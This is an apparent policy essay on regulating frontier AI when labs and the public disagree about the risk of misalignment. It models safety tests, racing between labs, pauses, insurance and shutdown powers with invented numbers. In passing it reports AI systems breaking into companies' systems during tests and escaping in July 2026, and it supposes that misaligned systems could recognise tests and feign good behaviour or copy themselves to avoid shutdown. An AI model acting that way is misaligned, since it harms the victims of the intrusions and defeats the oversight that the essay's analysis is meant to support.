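Testing can itself do damage. In other incidents in 2026, models from several labs broke into real companies' systems during security tests that were never meant to reach them. Limiting the number of customers would not have prevented these break-ins or the escape in July, so a regulator worried about misalignment would also need rules for how labs test and use their systems internally. But the incidents do support one part of the argument for trials, because the damage was limited and gave labs and regulators information they could use before something worse happened.

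### Learning by waiting, by using and by developing

How cautious a regulator should be depends on how people learn about the danger. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns simply as time passes without a disaster. In their main example, a new technology has a 20% chance of eventually proving disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology cannot go back to the old one. Their formula implies that the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

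The best policy is then to start with the least dangerous sectors and expand slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly partly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, if the technology will keep improving quickly for a long time, most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay forgoes few of them.

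Acemoglu and Lensman also explain that a uniform tax may not be enough, because it can slow adoption in every sector but cannot change which sectors adopt first. For example, if AI-generated disinformation were profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, one of the most dangerous uses of AI might also be one of the earliest. They suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely while high-risk ones wait until a set date. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that people learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, but people may learn little about the dangers of AI systems that nobody runs.

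The economist Joshua Gans assumed the opposite, that people learn about the harm by using the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues summarize his results as showing that this learning can justify faster adoption, as long as the adoption is reversible.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies an earlier stage, in which a developer learns privately about the dangers while doing research. Research is irreversible in the model, because people cannot unlearn what they discover, such as how to build a bomb. The developer and the regulator start from the same prior, but the developer wants to go further, for instance because it bears only part of the harm. The regulator does not know what the developer will find out, or when, and wants a rule that does as well as possible in the worst case.

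The best rule is a fixed fee for starting, no charge for each further step of research, and a hard limit on how far the research may go. With no charge on each step, the developer responds fully to bad news. The developer is also more eager to continue than the regulator, so whenever the developer wants to stop, the regulator would too.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the lab in the release example would bear 40 of the loss of 100 and keep the whole benefit. It would want to continue if the probability of misalignment were below 20%, while society would want to continue only if it were below 9.1%. If months without an accident lowered everyone's estimate from 19% to 15%, the lab would continue with more confidence, although society would still expect to lose 6.5. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a tax that rises steadily with the amount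 of research, the regulator's worst-case losses from this pattern can be unlimited.

The limit need not be permanent. If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the limit as its own estimate changes, without relying on what the developer says it has found. This is a strong argument for giving regulators their own experts. But the initial limit depends on a prior that both sides share. If the lab initially puts the odds of misalignment at 2% and the public puts them at 20%, somebody still has to choose which estimate to use.

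| Model | How people learn about the danger | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time passes | Slow adoption, starting with the safest sectors |
| Gans, as summarized by Guerreiro and colleagues | People use the technology | Faster adoption, if it is reversible |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A limited number of people use it | A capped trial, then approval or withdrawal |
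| Koh and Sanguanmoo | The developer does research | Research without extra charges up to a hard limit |

A limit on development seems the most relevant of these for misalignment, since a system can escape or do damage before it is released. It is also the hardest to enforce, because most of the evidence is inside the lab.

### Labs that race without being optimists

A lab may also release a dangerous system while fully accepting the public's estimate of the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race between two developers in which the first to deploy takes the whole prize, but both suffer if the system is misaligned. Suppose the prize is 10, a catastrophe costs each lab 100, and deploying costs 1. At a 20% chance of misalignment, a lab that deploys first can expect

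0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 100 − 1 = −13

If its rival deploys first, the lab gets no prize but still faces the risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −20. Deploying is therefore better by 7. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, the expected payoffs would be −193 and −200, still a difference of 7. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whoever deploys first, so its size doesn't affect the comparison.

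The paper calls the result a "suicide region", a range of prizes for which labs deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With these numbers, the range runs from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile in itself, without changing the prize that starts the race.

This depends on the lab being sure that its rival will deploy. The next table compares that case with one in which the rival waits. (The second case goes beyond the paper's calculation.)

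| Lab's estimate of misalignment | If the rival waits | If the rival is about to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Deploy: +6.8; wait: 0 | Deploy: +6.8; wait: −2 |
| 20% | Deploy: −13; wait: 0 | Deploy: −13; wait: −20 |

An optimistic lab deploys whatever its rival does, but a pessimistic lab deploys only if it expects its rival to. Two pessimistic labs that could trust each other would therefore both wait. Two labs that both accept the public's 20% estimate of the odds of misalignment are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, rejects that comparison in its title.

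A lab has more reason to deploy first if it thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% for its own system and 20% for the rival's, deploying first is better by 18 instead of 7, and 10 of the 18 comes from the lower chance of catastrophe. That part grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the labs most afraid of disaster may race the hardest.

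For the same reason, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself. That seems too strong. A disaster might persuade labs that nobody yet knows how to build an aligned system, and if the labs put the chance of success below 10%, the prize in this example would no longer justify deploying. A disaster could also lead governments to change the rules, as the paper acknowledges.

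Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with more than two firms. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. The reason, Dziuda says in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), is again that staying out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe.

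This could explain why some heads of AI labs warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that applied to every lab would let each keep up without sacrificing safety. This explanation fits the September 2026 endorsements of a slowdown better than optimism does, since a lab that sincerely saw little danger would have less reason to want one. The endorsements would also fit a wish to keep rivals behind.

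### Different causes need different remedies

| Why a lab releases a dangerous system | What would help | What would not help much |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores harm to others | Making it pay for the harm, if it can | Better evidence of harm to others |
| It sincerely expects little harm | Capped trials and outside approval, or evidence that changes its mind | Making it pay for the harm afterwards |
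| It fears that a rival will deploy first | Limits on all labs that each can verify, a shared prize, fewer competitors | Warnings about how terrible a catastrophe would be |

Policies meant to stop labs from racing can fail to deter a lab that thinks misalignment is unlikely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that a lab deposit money before it deploys a system. According to the text, the lab would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In the paper's formula, however, the lab loses the deposit only if the system is misaligned. Suppose the deposit is 200, which is twice each lab's loss from a catastrophe, as the paper recommends. Under the formula, a lab that puts the risk at 2% expects to lose only 4, so it still deploys. Under the rule in the text, it would lose 200 for certain, so it would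 wait for the certificate. The rule in the text is much better suited to a dispute about the odds. No lab could deposit twice the losses from a global catastrophe, but the paper points out that a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments.

Sharing the prize would reduce the advantage of being first. With a 20% risk and the numbers above, the paper's formula implies that the loser would have to receive about 49% of the prize for labs to be as cautious as society wants. Few companies or governments would agree to that. Monitoring can reassure labs while their rivals are still far from success, but it may make them rush once they see that a rival is almost ready. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

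Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that limiting computing power and other resources can backfire. Extra resources make the technology safer when there are few firms, because firms spend some of them on safety, but more dangerous when the number of firms is above the critical number. They see merit in having fewer competitors and in a cautious public project, which could lead private firms to slow down too. Both ideas raise problems that the account of their model does not resolve. Fewer competitors could mean higher prices and more power for the remaining companies, and a public project would need a government that stayed cautious under pressure to win.

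The two-stage rule could address both optimism and racing if it applied to every lab that might deploy first. Guerreiro and colleagues model only one developer and one country, and they acknowledge that harm across borders calls for international cooperation. If a single country adopted the rule, the rule would restrain that country's optimistic developers. It might also lead a foreign rival to expect less competition. Whether that rival then slowed down or deployed first would depend on why it was racing.

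## Which regulations every reasonable prior would endorse

A regulator who cannot tell whether the lab's 2% or the public's 20% is the better estimate can look for rules that are worthwhile under both. In the release example, that means considering a third option besides releasing the system or holding it back.

### Testing before release

Suppose the lab can run a safety test first and will release the system only if it passes. The test costs 1, catches 80% of misaligned systems and wrongly blocks 5% of aligned ones. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.) An aligned system then passes 95% of the time and brings the benefit of 10. A misaligned one slips through 20% of the time and causes the loss of 100. For a prior p, testing first is worth

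0.95 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.20 × 100 × p − 1 = 8.5 − 29.5p

| Choice | Value at the lab's 2% | Value at the public's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | +7.8 | −12 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Test first | +7.91 | +2.6 |

Testing is now both sides' first choice. It beats immediate release, which is worth 10 − 110p, if p is above 1.5/80.5, or about 1.9%. It beats holding back if p is below 8.5/29.5, or about 28.8%. Everyone whose estimate of p falls between those two figures prefers the test, whichever side of the 9.1% cutoff they are on.

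Either result of the test would lead the public and the lab to agree on whether to release the system, even though they would still disagree about the odds of misalignment. A pass lowers the public's estimate from 20% to 5%, below the cutoff. A failure raises the lab's estimate from 2% to about 25%, well above it. A pass on the weaker test in the first section, which a misaligned system passed half the time, lowered the public's estimate only to 11%, so the public still opposed release.

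### Where the agreement ends

The lab barely supports the test. By its own estimate it gains 0.11 over immediate release, while the public gains 14.6. Someone who puts the odds of misalignment at 1% would skip the test, because immediate release is worth 8.9 and testing is worth 8.2. Someone who puts the odds at 40% would also reject the test, because even a system that passed would be too dangerous to release.

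The range also shrinks quickly if the test is worse or more expensive:

| Test | Priors for which testing first is the best choice |
|---|---|
| Costs 1, catches 80% | 1.9% to 28.8% |
| Costs 3, catches 80% | 4.3% to 22.0% |
| Costs 1, catches 30% | 4.9% to 10.7% |

The lab would endorse the test at a cost of up to about 1.1, and the public at a cost of up to 3.6. Neither would endorse a test that catches only 30% of misaligned systems.

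A critic might well expect such a poor test, for instance because a misaligned system could recognize the test and behave well. At a prior of 20%, this critic values testing first at −7.4, which is worse than holding the system back but better than releasing it immediately, at −12. The critic should therefore vote for a law that requires testing if labs would otherwise release their systems untested, and against it if they would otherwise have to wait.

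Foreign competition can also end the agreement, by giving the lab a reason to oppose testing. Suppose the test takes long enough that a foreign rival might release first, while an immediate release would keep the rival off the market. Suppose also that both the lab and the public put the rival's chance of misalignment at 15%, which makes its release worth −6.5. By the lab's estimate, testing is then a mistake if it carries even a 1% chance of losing the race. The public would still favor testing however likely the rival was to win, because it values the rival's release at −6.5 and the lab's immediate release at −12.

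### Is this agreement spurious?

Labs and their critics may both welcome tests, the labs because they expect to pass and the critics because they expect failures. This looks like the case in which supporters and opponents of strict controls both wanted an early release, each hoping for an outcome the other feared.

Both the lab and the public expect the system to pass the test, with probabilities of 93.5% and 80%. Anyone who thought failure more likely than not would have to put the probability of misalignment above 60%, and would rather hold the system back without a test. The test is worthwhile to each side only because the result could change its decision. Without a test, the lab would release the system and the public would hold it back, so the lab can gain only if the system fails and the public only if it passes.

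Even so, Mongin's weaker Pareto principle does not apply here. It covers a unanimous preference only if people agree on which events are more likely, and the lab and the public disagree about failures. The lab thinks a failure would probably be a false alarm (a 4.9% chance that the system is aligned and fails, against 1.6% that it is misaligned and fails), while the public thinks it would probably be genuine (4% against 16%). As with Carol and Dan, the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the events. If the analyst listed only "aligned" and "misaligned", both sides would rank them the same way and the principle would apply.

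Testing easily meets the other two criteria. No-betting Pareto dominance requires a single belief under which both sides would prefer testing. A 10% probability of misalignment is enough, since testing is then worth 5.55, compared with −1 for immediate release and 0 for holding back. The belief-neutral criterion requires testing to be the best option under every prior from 2% to 20%. It is, because its advantage over each alternative is linear in p and positive at both ends of that range.

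The verdicts differ because Mongin's criterion concerns whether people's reasons match, while the other two concern whether the choice would still be good if people's beliefs matched. The early release fails all three criteria, because no shared belief could make it attractive to both groups. The safety test fails only Mongin's criterion. The other two seem more useful to a regulator, because they show whether one side's support depends on the other side being mistaken.

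This agreement depends on the lab counting everyone's losses. A lab that counted only a tenth of the loss would expect 9.6 from immediate release and 8.27 from testing, so it would refuse to test. The no-betting test would then be unable to rank the two options, because someone involved objects. Testing would still be better by the belief-neutral criterion, which adds up everyone's well-being. That criterion therefore supports requiring testing by law.

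### When free information can hurt

A well-known theorem explains much of the appeal of testing. If one person maximizes expected utility, revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and can act on the result, free information never makes that person worse off in expectation. In symbols,

E[max over a of E(u(a) | result)] ≥ max over a of E(u(a))

where a is the choice and u(a) is its utility. On the left, the person sees the result and then chooses. On the right, the person chooses without it. Someone who has seen the result can always ignore it and make the same choice as before, so the left side cannot be smaller. It is larger if some result would change the choice. Guerreiro and colleagues use this step to prove that a developer always values the information from a larger trial.

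If the safety test were free, it would be worth 1.11 to the lab and 3.6 to the public. It would be worth most, about 6.8, to someone exactly at the cutoff, who sees releasing and not releasing as equally good. It would be worth nothing to someone whose estimate is 0.5%, because even a failed test would raise that estimate only to 7.4%, and they would still release.

The theorem does not show that people gain from a test they must obey. If a law made the person with a 0.5% prior hold back after a failure, the free test would lower that person's expected value from 9.45 to 9.35.

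It also covers only one decision-maker. Suppose the lab and the public both put misalignment at 30%, but the lab would bear only 40 of the loss of 100, so its own cutoff is 20%. Without further evidence it holds the system back. Now someone offers a free test that aligned systems always pass and misaligned ones pass half the time. A pass lowers everyone's estimate to 17.6%, and the lab releases. Society's expected value falls from 0 to

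0.70 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −8

Society would have been better off without the information, even though it was free and correct. Information can also do harm between competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that developers who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety.

People can also read the same result in opposite ways. Suppose a critic thinks that misaligned systems always pass because they recognize tests, while 5% of aligned ones fail by accident. A pass raises the critic's estimate of misalignment slightly, from 20% to 20.8%, but reassures everyone else. More tests of this kind would drive the two sides further apart, so they need to agree on what a result would mean before they run the test.

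### What each measure requires people to believe

If a measure costs c in every case and prevents a loss of L when the system is misaligned, releasing the system with the measure is better than releasing it without whenever p, the prior probability of misalignment, is above c/L. A cheap measure can therefore be worth adopting even when p is small. The next table applies this to the main proposals, again with invented costs and effects. The third column gives the prior above which releasing with the measure is better than releasing under no new rules, and the fourth gives the prior below which releasing with the measure is better than holding the system back.

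| Measure | Assumption | Beats unregulated release above | Beats holding back below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Costs 0.02, prevents 5% of the loss | 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Independent evaluators | The test above, with a binding result | 1.9% | 28.8% |
| Staged release | Costs 5% of the benefit; the first stage does a tenth of the harm and reveals 80% of misaligned systems | 0.7% | 25.3% |
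| Liability with compulsory insurance | The premium equals the insurer's expected loss | Depends on the insurer's prior | Depends on the insurer's prior |
| Capacity to halt | Costs 0.2, prevents a quarter of the loss | 0.8% | 11.5% |
| Pause triggered by an agreed finding | The finding occurs in half of misaligned systems and 1% of aligned ones | 0.2% | 16.5% |
| Safety research | Costs 0.1, cuts the chance of misalignment by a tenth | 0.9% | 10.0% |
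| Unconditional pause | Nothing is released | 9.1% | Same as holding back |
| No new rules | The system is released as it is | Same as unregulated release | 9.1% |

The lab, which puts the odds of misalignment at 2%, would accept each of the first eight measures except the unconditional pause, provided the insurer's premium was not too high. The public, which puts the odds at 20%, would accept a release only with testing or in stages. It would also want the cheaper measures as improvements, but would still oppose a release that had only those.

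The exact figures matter less than the ratio of cost to benefit. A lab that thought reporting cost ten times as much would need a prior of at least 4% to support it. If the loss from misalignment were 1,000 instead of 100, much smaller priors would be enough.

The lab and the public can agree on each measure separately but disagree on all of them together. After the system passes the test, the lab puts the chance of misalignment at 0.4%. It would want a capacity to halt only if that chance were at least 0.8%, and a staged release only if it were at least 0.7%. The public, then at 5%, would still want both. Legislators who combine rules that the lab would support individually can therefore lose its support.

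### Disclosure and incident reports

Current law has gone furthest with the least burdensome measures. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, the law requires developers to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, risks and safety incidents, and the largest developers to publish a safety framework every year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers have 15 days to report an incident and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

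New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents to 72 hours. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (張, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, 2026). New York's attorney general has announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

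CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including voluntary commitments by AI companies. All nine ask developers to write and publish a safety plan, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. People with very different priors could all support such modest duties, so the convergence is roughly what the calculation predicts. But industry influence could also explain it. CSIS observes that the laws that passed mirror existing industry practice, and that stricter bills failed. According to 張, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then came out in favor of it a month after the governor signed it.

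Reports can also help with the underlying disagreement. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and that evidence could narrow the range of priors a regulator has to take seriously.

For this to work, the law has to cover the right events. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in of July 2026. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake. All the current American bills that CSIS examined define catastrophic risk by a high threshold, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A high threshold may be sensible for penalties, but smaller failures usually come first and happen more often, so regulators can learn more from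 them.

### Who runs the test, and who has to obey it

Independent evaluation is much more controversial. California and New York both considered requiring it and then removed it from their bills. CSIS adds that the EU AI Act does not require it either. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, does require annual outside audits of the leading labs (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026)). But these audits test a lab's honesty more than its models' alignment, because the auditors check whether the lab has followed its own safety framework. A lab with a lenient framework could pass easily.

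Outside evaluators' access to evidence is improving faster than the law. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, which tests AI models, much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Five large developers have also agreed to let a federal center test models before release, according to CSIS. Such arrangements give people who distrust a lab a reason to trust its evidence, which matters if part of the disagreement comes from suspicion. They don't let the evaluators stop a release.

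That power matters when a lab bears only part of the harm. Suppose the lab that puts the odds of misalignment at 2% counts only a tenth of the loss, and its system fails the test. Its estimate rises to about 25%, but it would still release the system because it expects to gain about 5 (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10). The test would have cost 1 without changing the decision. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to automatically block the release of a system that had not passed independent safety tests. A lab may have good reasons not to promise this, since tests raise false alarms. But a lab that supports testing without such a commitment does not yet support the option in the release example.

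Nobody knows how good the tests are, either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that proposals for severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist, and that there is no pool of certified assessors. It estimates that building both will take several years. This is a serious problem for the agreement between the lab and the public, because neither would put testing first if real tests caught 30% of misaligned systems instead of 80%. The uncertainty is a reason to fund better tests soon and to distrust any law that treats a pass as proof of safety.

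California is trying to fill the gap. Two recently signed laws provide for independent organizations to verify AI safety and for a public register of AI auditors. In November 2026 a state report recommended compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, under state standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not yet law.

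### Stages, insurance and an off switch

A staged release has a wide range in the table because it limits the harm while people learn. As with the capped trials in the previous section, this works only if harm grows with the number of users. Otherwise, starting small would give up 5% of the benefit and prevent nothing. The table's range therefore applies to fraud, manipulation and careless errors, but only to forms of misalignment that become apparent before they cause their worst harm. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was voluntary, but the EU requires each member state to have a regulatory sandbox for AI by August 2027.

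Compulsory insurance makes the release decision depend mainly on the insurer's prior instead of the lab's. Before releasing its system, the lab would have to buy cover for the full loss of 100. If the insurer puts the probability of misalignment at q and charges its expected loss, the premium is 100q. The lab, which puts the probability at 2%, expects 9.8 in revenue, so it releases only if the insurer's estimate is below 9.8%. That is close to the cutoff, and the lab doesn't have to change its own estimate. The insurer also has a stronger incentive than the lab or the public to estimate the risk accurately, because it loses money if its estimate is too low and customers if its estimate is too high.

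Guerreiro and colleagues include compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than after-the-fact damages when a developer cannot pay in full. But they cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI from corporate policies, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Insurance therefore suits harm on the scale of the July break-in. If legislators demanded cover for extinction, nobody would sell it, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Legislators have made little progress even on ordinary liability, and the companies' representatives mostly avoided the subject at the New York hearing. In September, however, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

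A requirement that AI systems can be shut down was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS, whose comparison ends in June 2026, concluded that the idea had lost support. A few months later, after several break-ins, New York's governor said that her state could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the California report recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This suggests that incidents can change what is politically possible faster than argument can.

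OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough for many failures, but someone must first notice the problem and give the order. According to the nonprofits' complaint, OpenAI took days to notice the escape in July. A shutdown also fails if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or if anyone can download it. Faster detection may therefore be the most useful investment.

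### Pauses with a trigger and pauses without one

An optimist can accept a pause that begins only if evaluators find something alarming, because an optimist doubts that they will. The two sides would expect different results from this rule. In the table, though, it is better than both an unregulated release and holding back at any shared prior probability of misalignment from just 0.2% to 16.5%.

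The hard part is choosing what would trigger a pause. One promising candidate is the crux from the 2023 debate, a finding by METR or a similar group that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A law could name in advance the evaluators, the test and the result that would trigger the pause, so that nobody could reinterpret the finding afterwards. It would also have to say what would end the pause, or critics could reasonably treat it as a permanent ban.

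Existing proposals leave more to officials' judgment. California's report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models. OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the developer, though OpenAI both makes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

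Safety research has the fewest opponents. CSIS notes that even the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which otherwise favors deregulation, calls for investment in understanding and controlling AI systems. New York plans a research center at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 researchers and help the state review companies' safety frameworks. Even someone who wants no release today has a reason to fund research that might make a later release safe. The main doubt is whether this research can proceed without building more dangerous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report the argument that slowing AI would also slow alignment, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work.

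An unconditional pause requires much more pessimism. It beats an unregulated release for anyone who puts the odds of misalignment above 9.1%, but it beats testing first only for someone who puts them above 28.8% or thinks that tests are poor. Many supporters of a "ban" want a less strict policy, a pause with conditions for ending it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, for example, called for prohibiting superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. However, scientists who have disagreed for years may not reach a consensus soon.

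The usual objection is that a country that stopped alone would let its rivals take the lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage, and they reply with a model of two states that can either race or pause. In a simplified version, the states are equally capable, a safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, the figure they use. Breaking a joint pause then has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause gives a state an even chance of winning safely later, which is worth 0.5, so it is the better choice if C is above about 2.3.

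So if losing control would be more than about twice as bad as victory would be good, neither state would want to be the first to break a joint pause. But this threshold also depends on the estimated odds. A government that put the risk at 2% would keep the pause only if C were above 24, while one that put it at 20% would keep it if C were above 1.5. If the other state is certain to race, pausing leaves the risk in place and gives up the chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this a problem of trust, because both a joint pause and a joint race can last. In their full model, a state with a large lead may pause even while its rival races, since it can still expect to win.

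Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense if the opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country can influence what its opponent does. They also argue that racing creates dangers besides misalignment, such as a war started to stop a rival from getting ahead. This weakens the case for racing even for a government confident that its own systems are aligned. It does not show that a joint pause could be verified, a problem that Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge.

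### The case for no new rules

Given the costs in the table, someone would have to put the probability of misalignment below 0.2% to reject every measure on expected value alone. That makes "no new rules" hard to defend on priors, but people may still hold that position because they think the rules would cost far more than the table assumes or that large companies would shape them to keep out competitors.

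Few organizations that favor light regulation oppose every rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace of change is a good argument against writing today's tests into law, but a weaker one against giving a regulator the power to update them. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

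The United States nevertheless had no general federal law on private AI systems as of November 4, 2026. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and continued opposition from President Trump. The Senate draft would also override state laws. That could be worthwhile for supporters of testing if the federal rule were binding, but a weak one could leave them with less than Illinois already requires. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that members of the new Congress want stricter rules but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Londono sees this as an opportunity for light-touch rules.

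### What voters say they want

Independent safety standards had the support of 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, and 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, so support for standards is only partly about misalignment.

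Polls on stopping AI give less consistent results. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% of voters support a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half oppose companies building superintelligent systems. Roussel and colleagues cite a figure of 64% for those who want no superintelligence until developers show that it is safe and controllable. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development, not stop it.

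These results may not conflict, since someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better versions of today's chatbots. People also tend to approve of safety measures when a pollster mentions no drawbacks. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether respondents would accept a test that delayed a useful system by six months, and whether they would accept its release if it passed. The lab and the public in the release example agree only if the public would answer yes to both questions.

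### Objections from both sides

Some critics think governments should prioritize resilience over restricting AI. They argue that AI will spread whatever any one country does, so society should prepare to withstand failures by securing its software, power grids and hospitals. Restrictions may also keep useful tools away from the people who defend these systems. CSIS describes a case that supports this worry, in which the US government barred non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

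Resilience is attractive by the same arithmetic as the other measures. Suppose better defenses cost 0.5 and halve the loss from misalignment. They improve on an unregulated release for anyone who puts the odds of misalignment above 1%, and they raise the cutoff for release from 9.1% to about 15.8%. The public, at 20%, would still object, but the expected value of release by their odds would rise from −12 to −2.5. This is a strong case for building defenses, but a much weaker one for relying on them alone, because backup power and patched software would help against a system that causes an accident but might do little against one that could outwit the people running the defenses.

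People who want a ban raise the opposite objection, that testing makes dangerous releases respectable. If each system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, as the public estimates, a test that catches 80% of misaligned systems still leaves a 4% chance of releasing one (0.20 × 0.20). If labs developed twenty systems with independent risks, the chance of releasing at least one misaligned system would be about 56%. By the lab's estimate it would be about 8%. A testing rule that seems acceptable for one release may therefore be unacceptable for many.

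Supporters of testing can reply that releasing all twenty systems untested would carry a far higher total risk, about 99% by the public's estimate. But this reply works only for people who expect the releases to happen anyway. To keep the total risk below 10% by the public's estimate, evaluators would have to catch more than 97% of misaligned systems.
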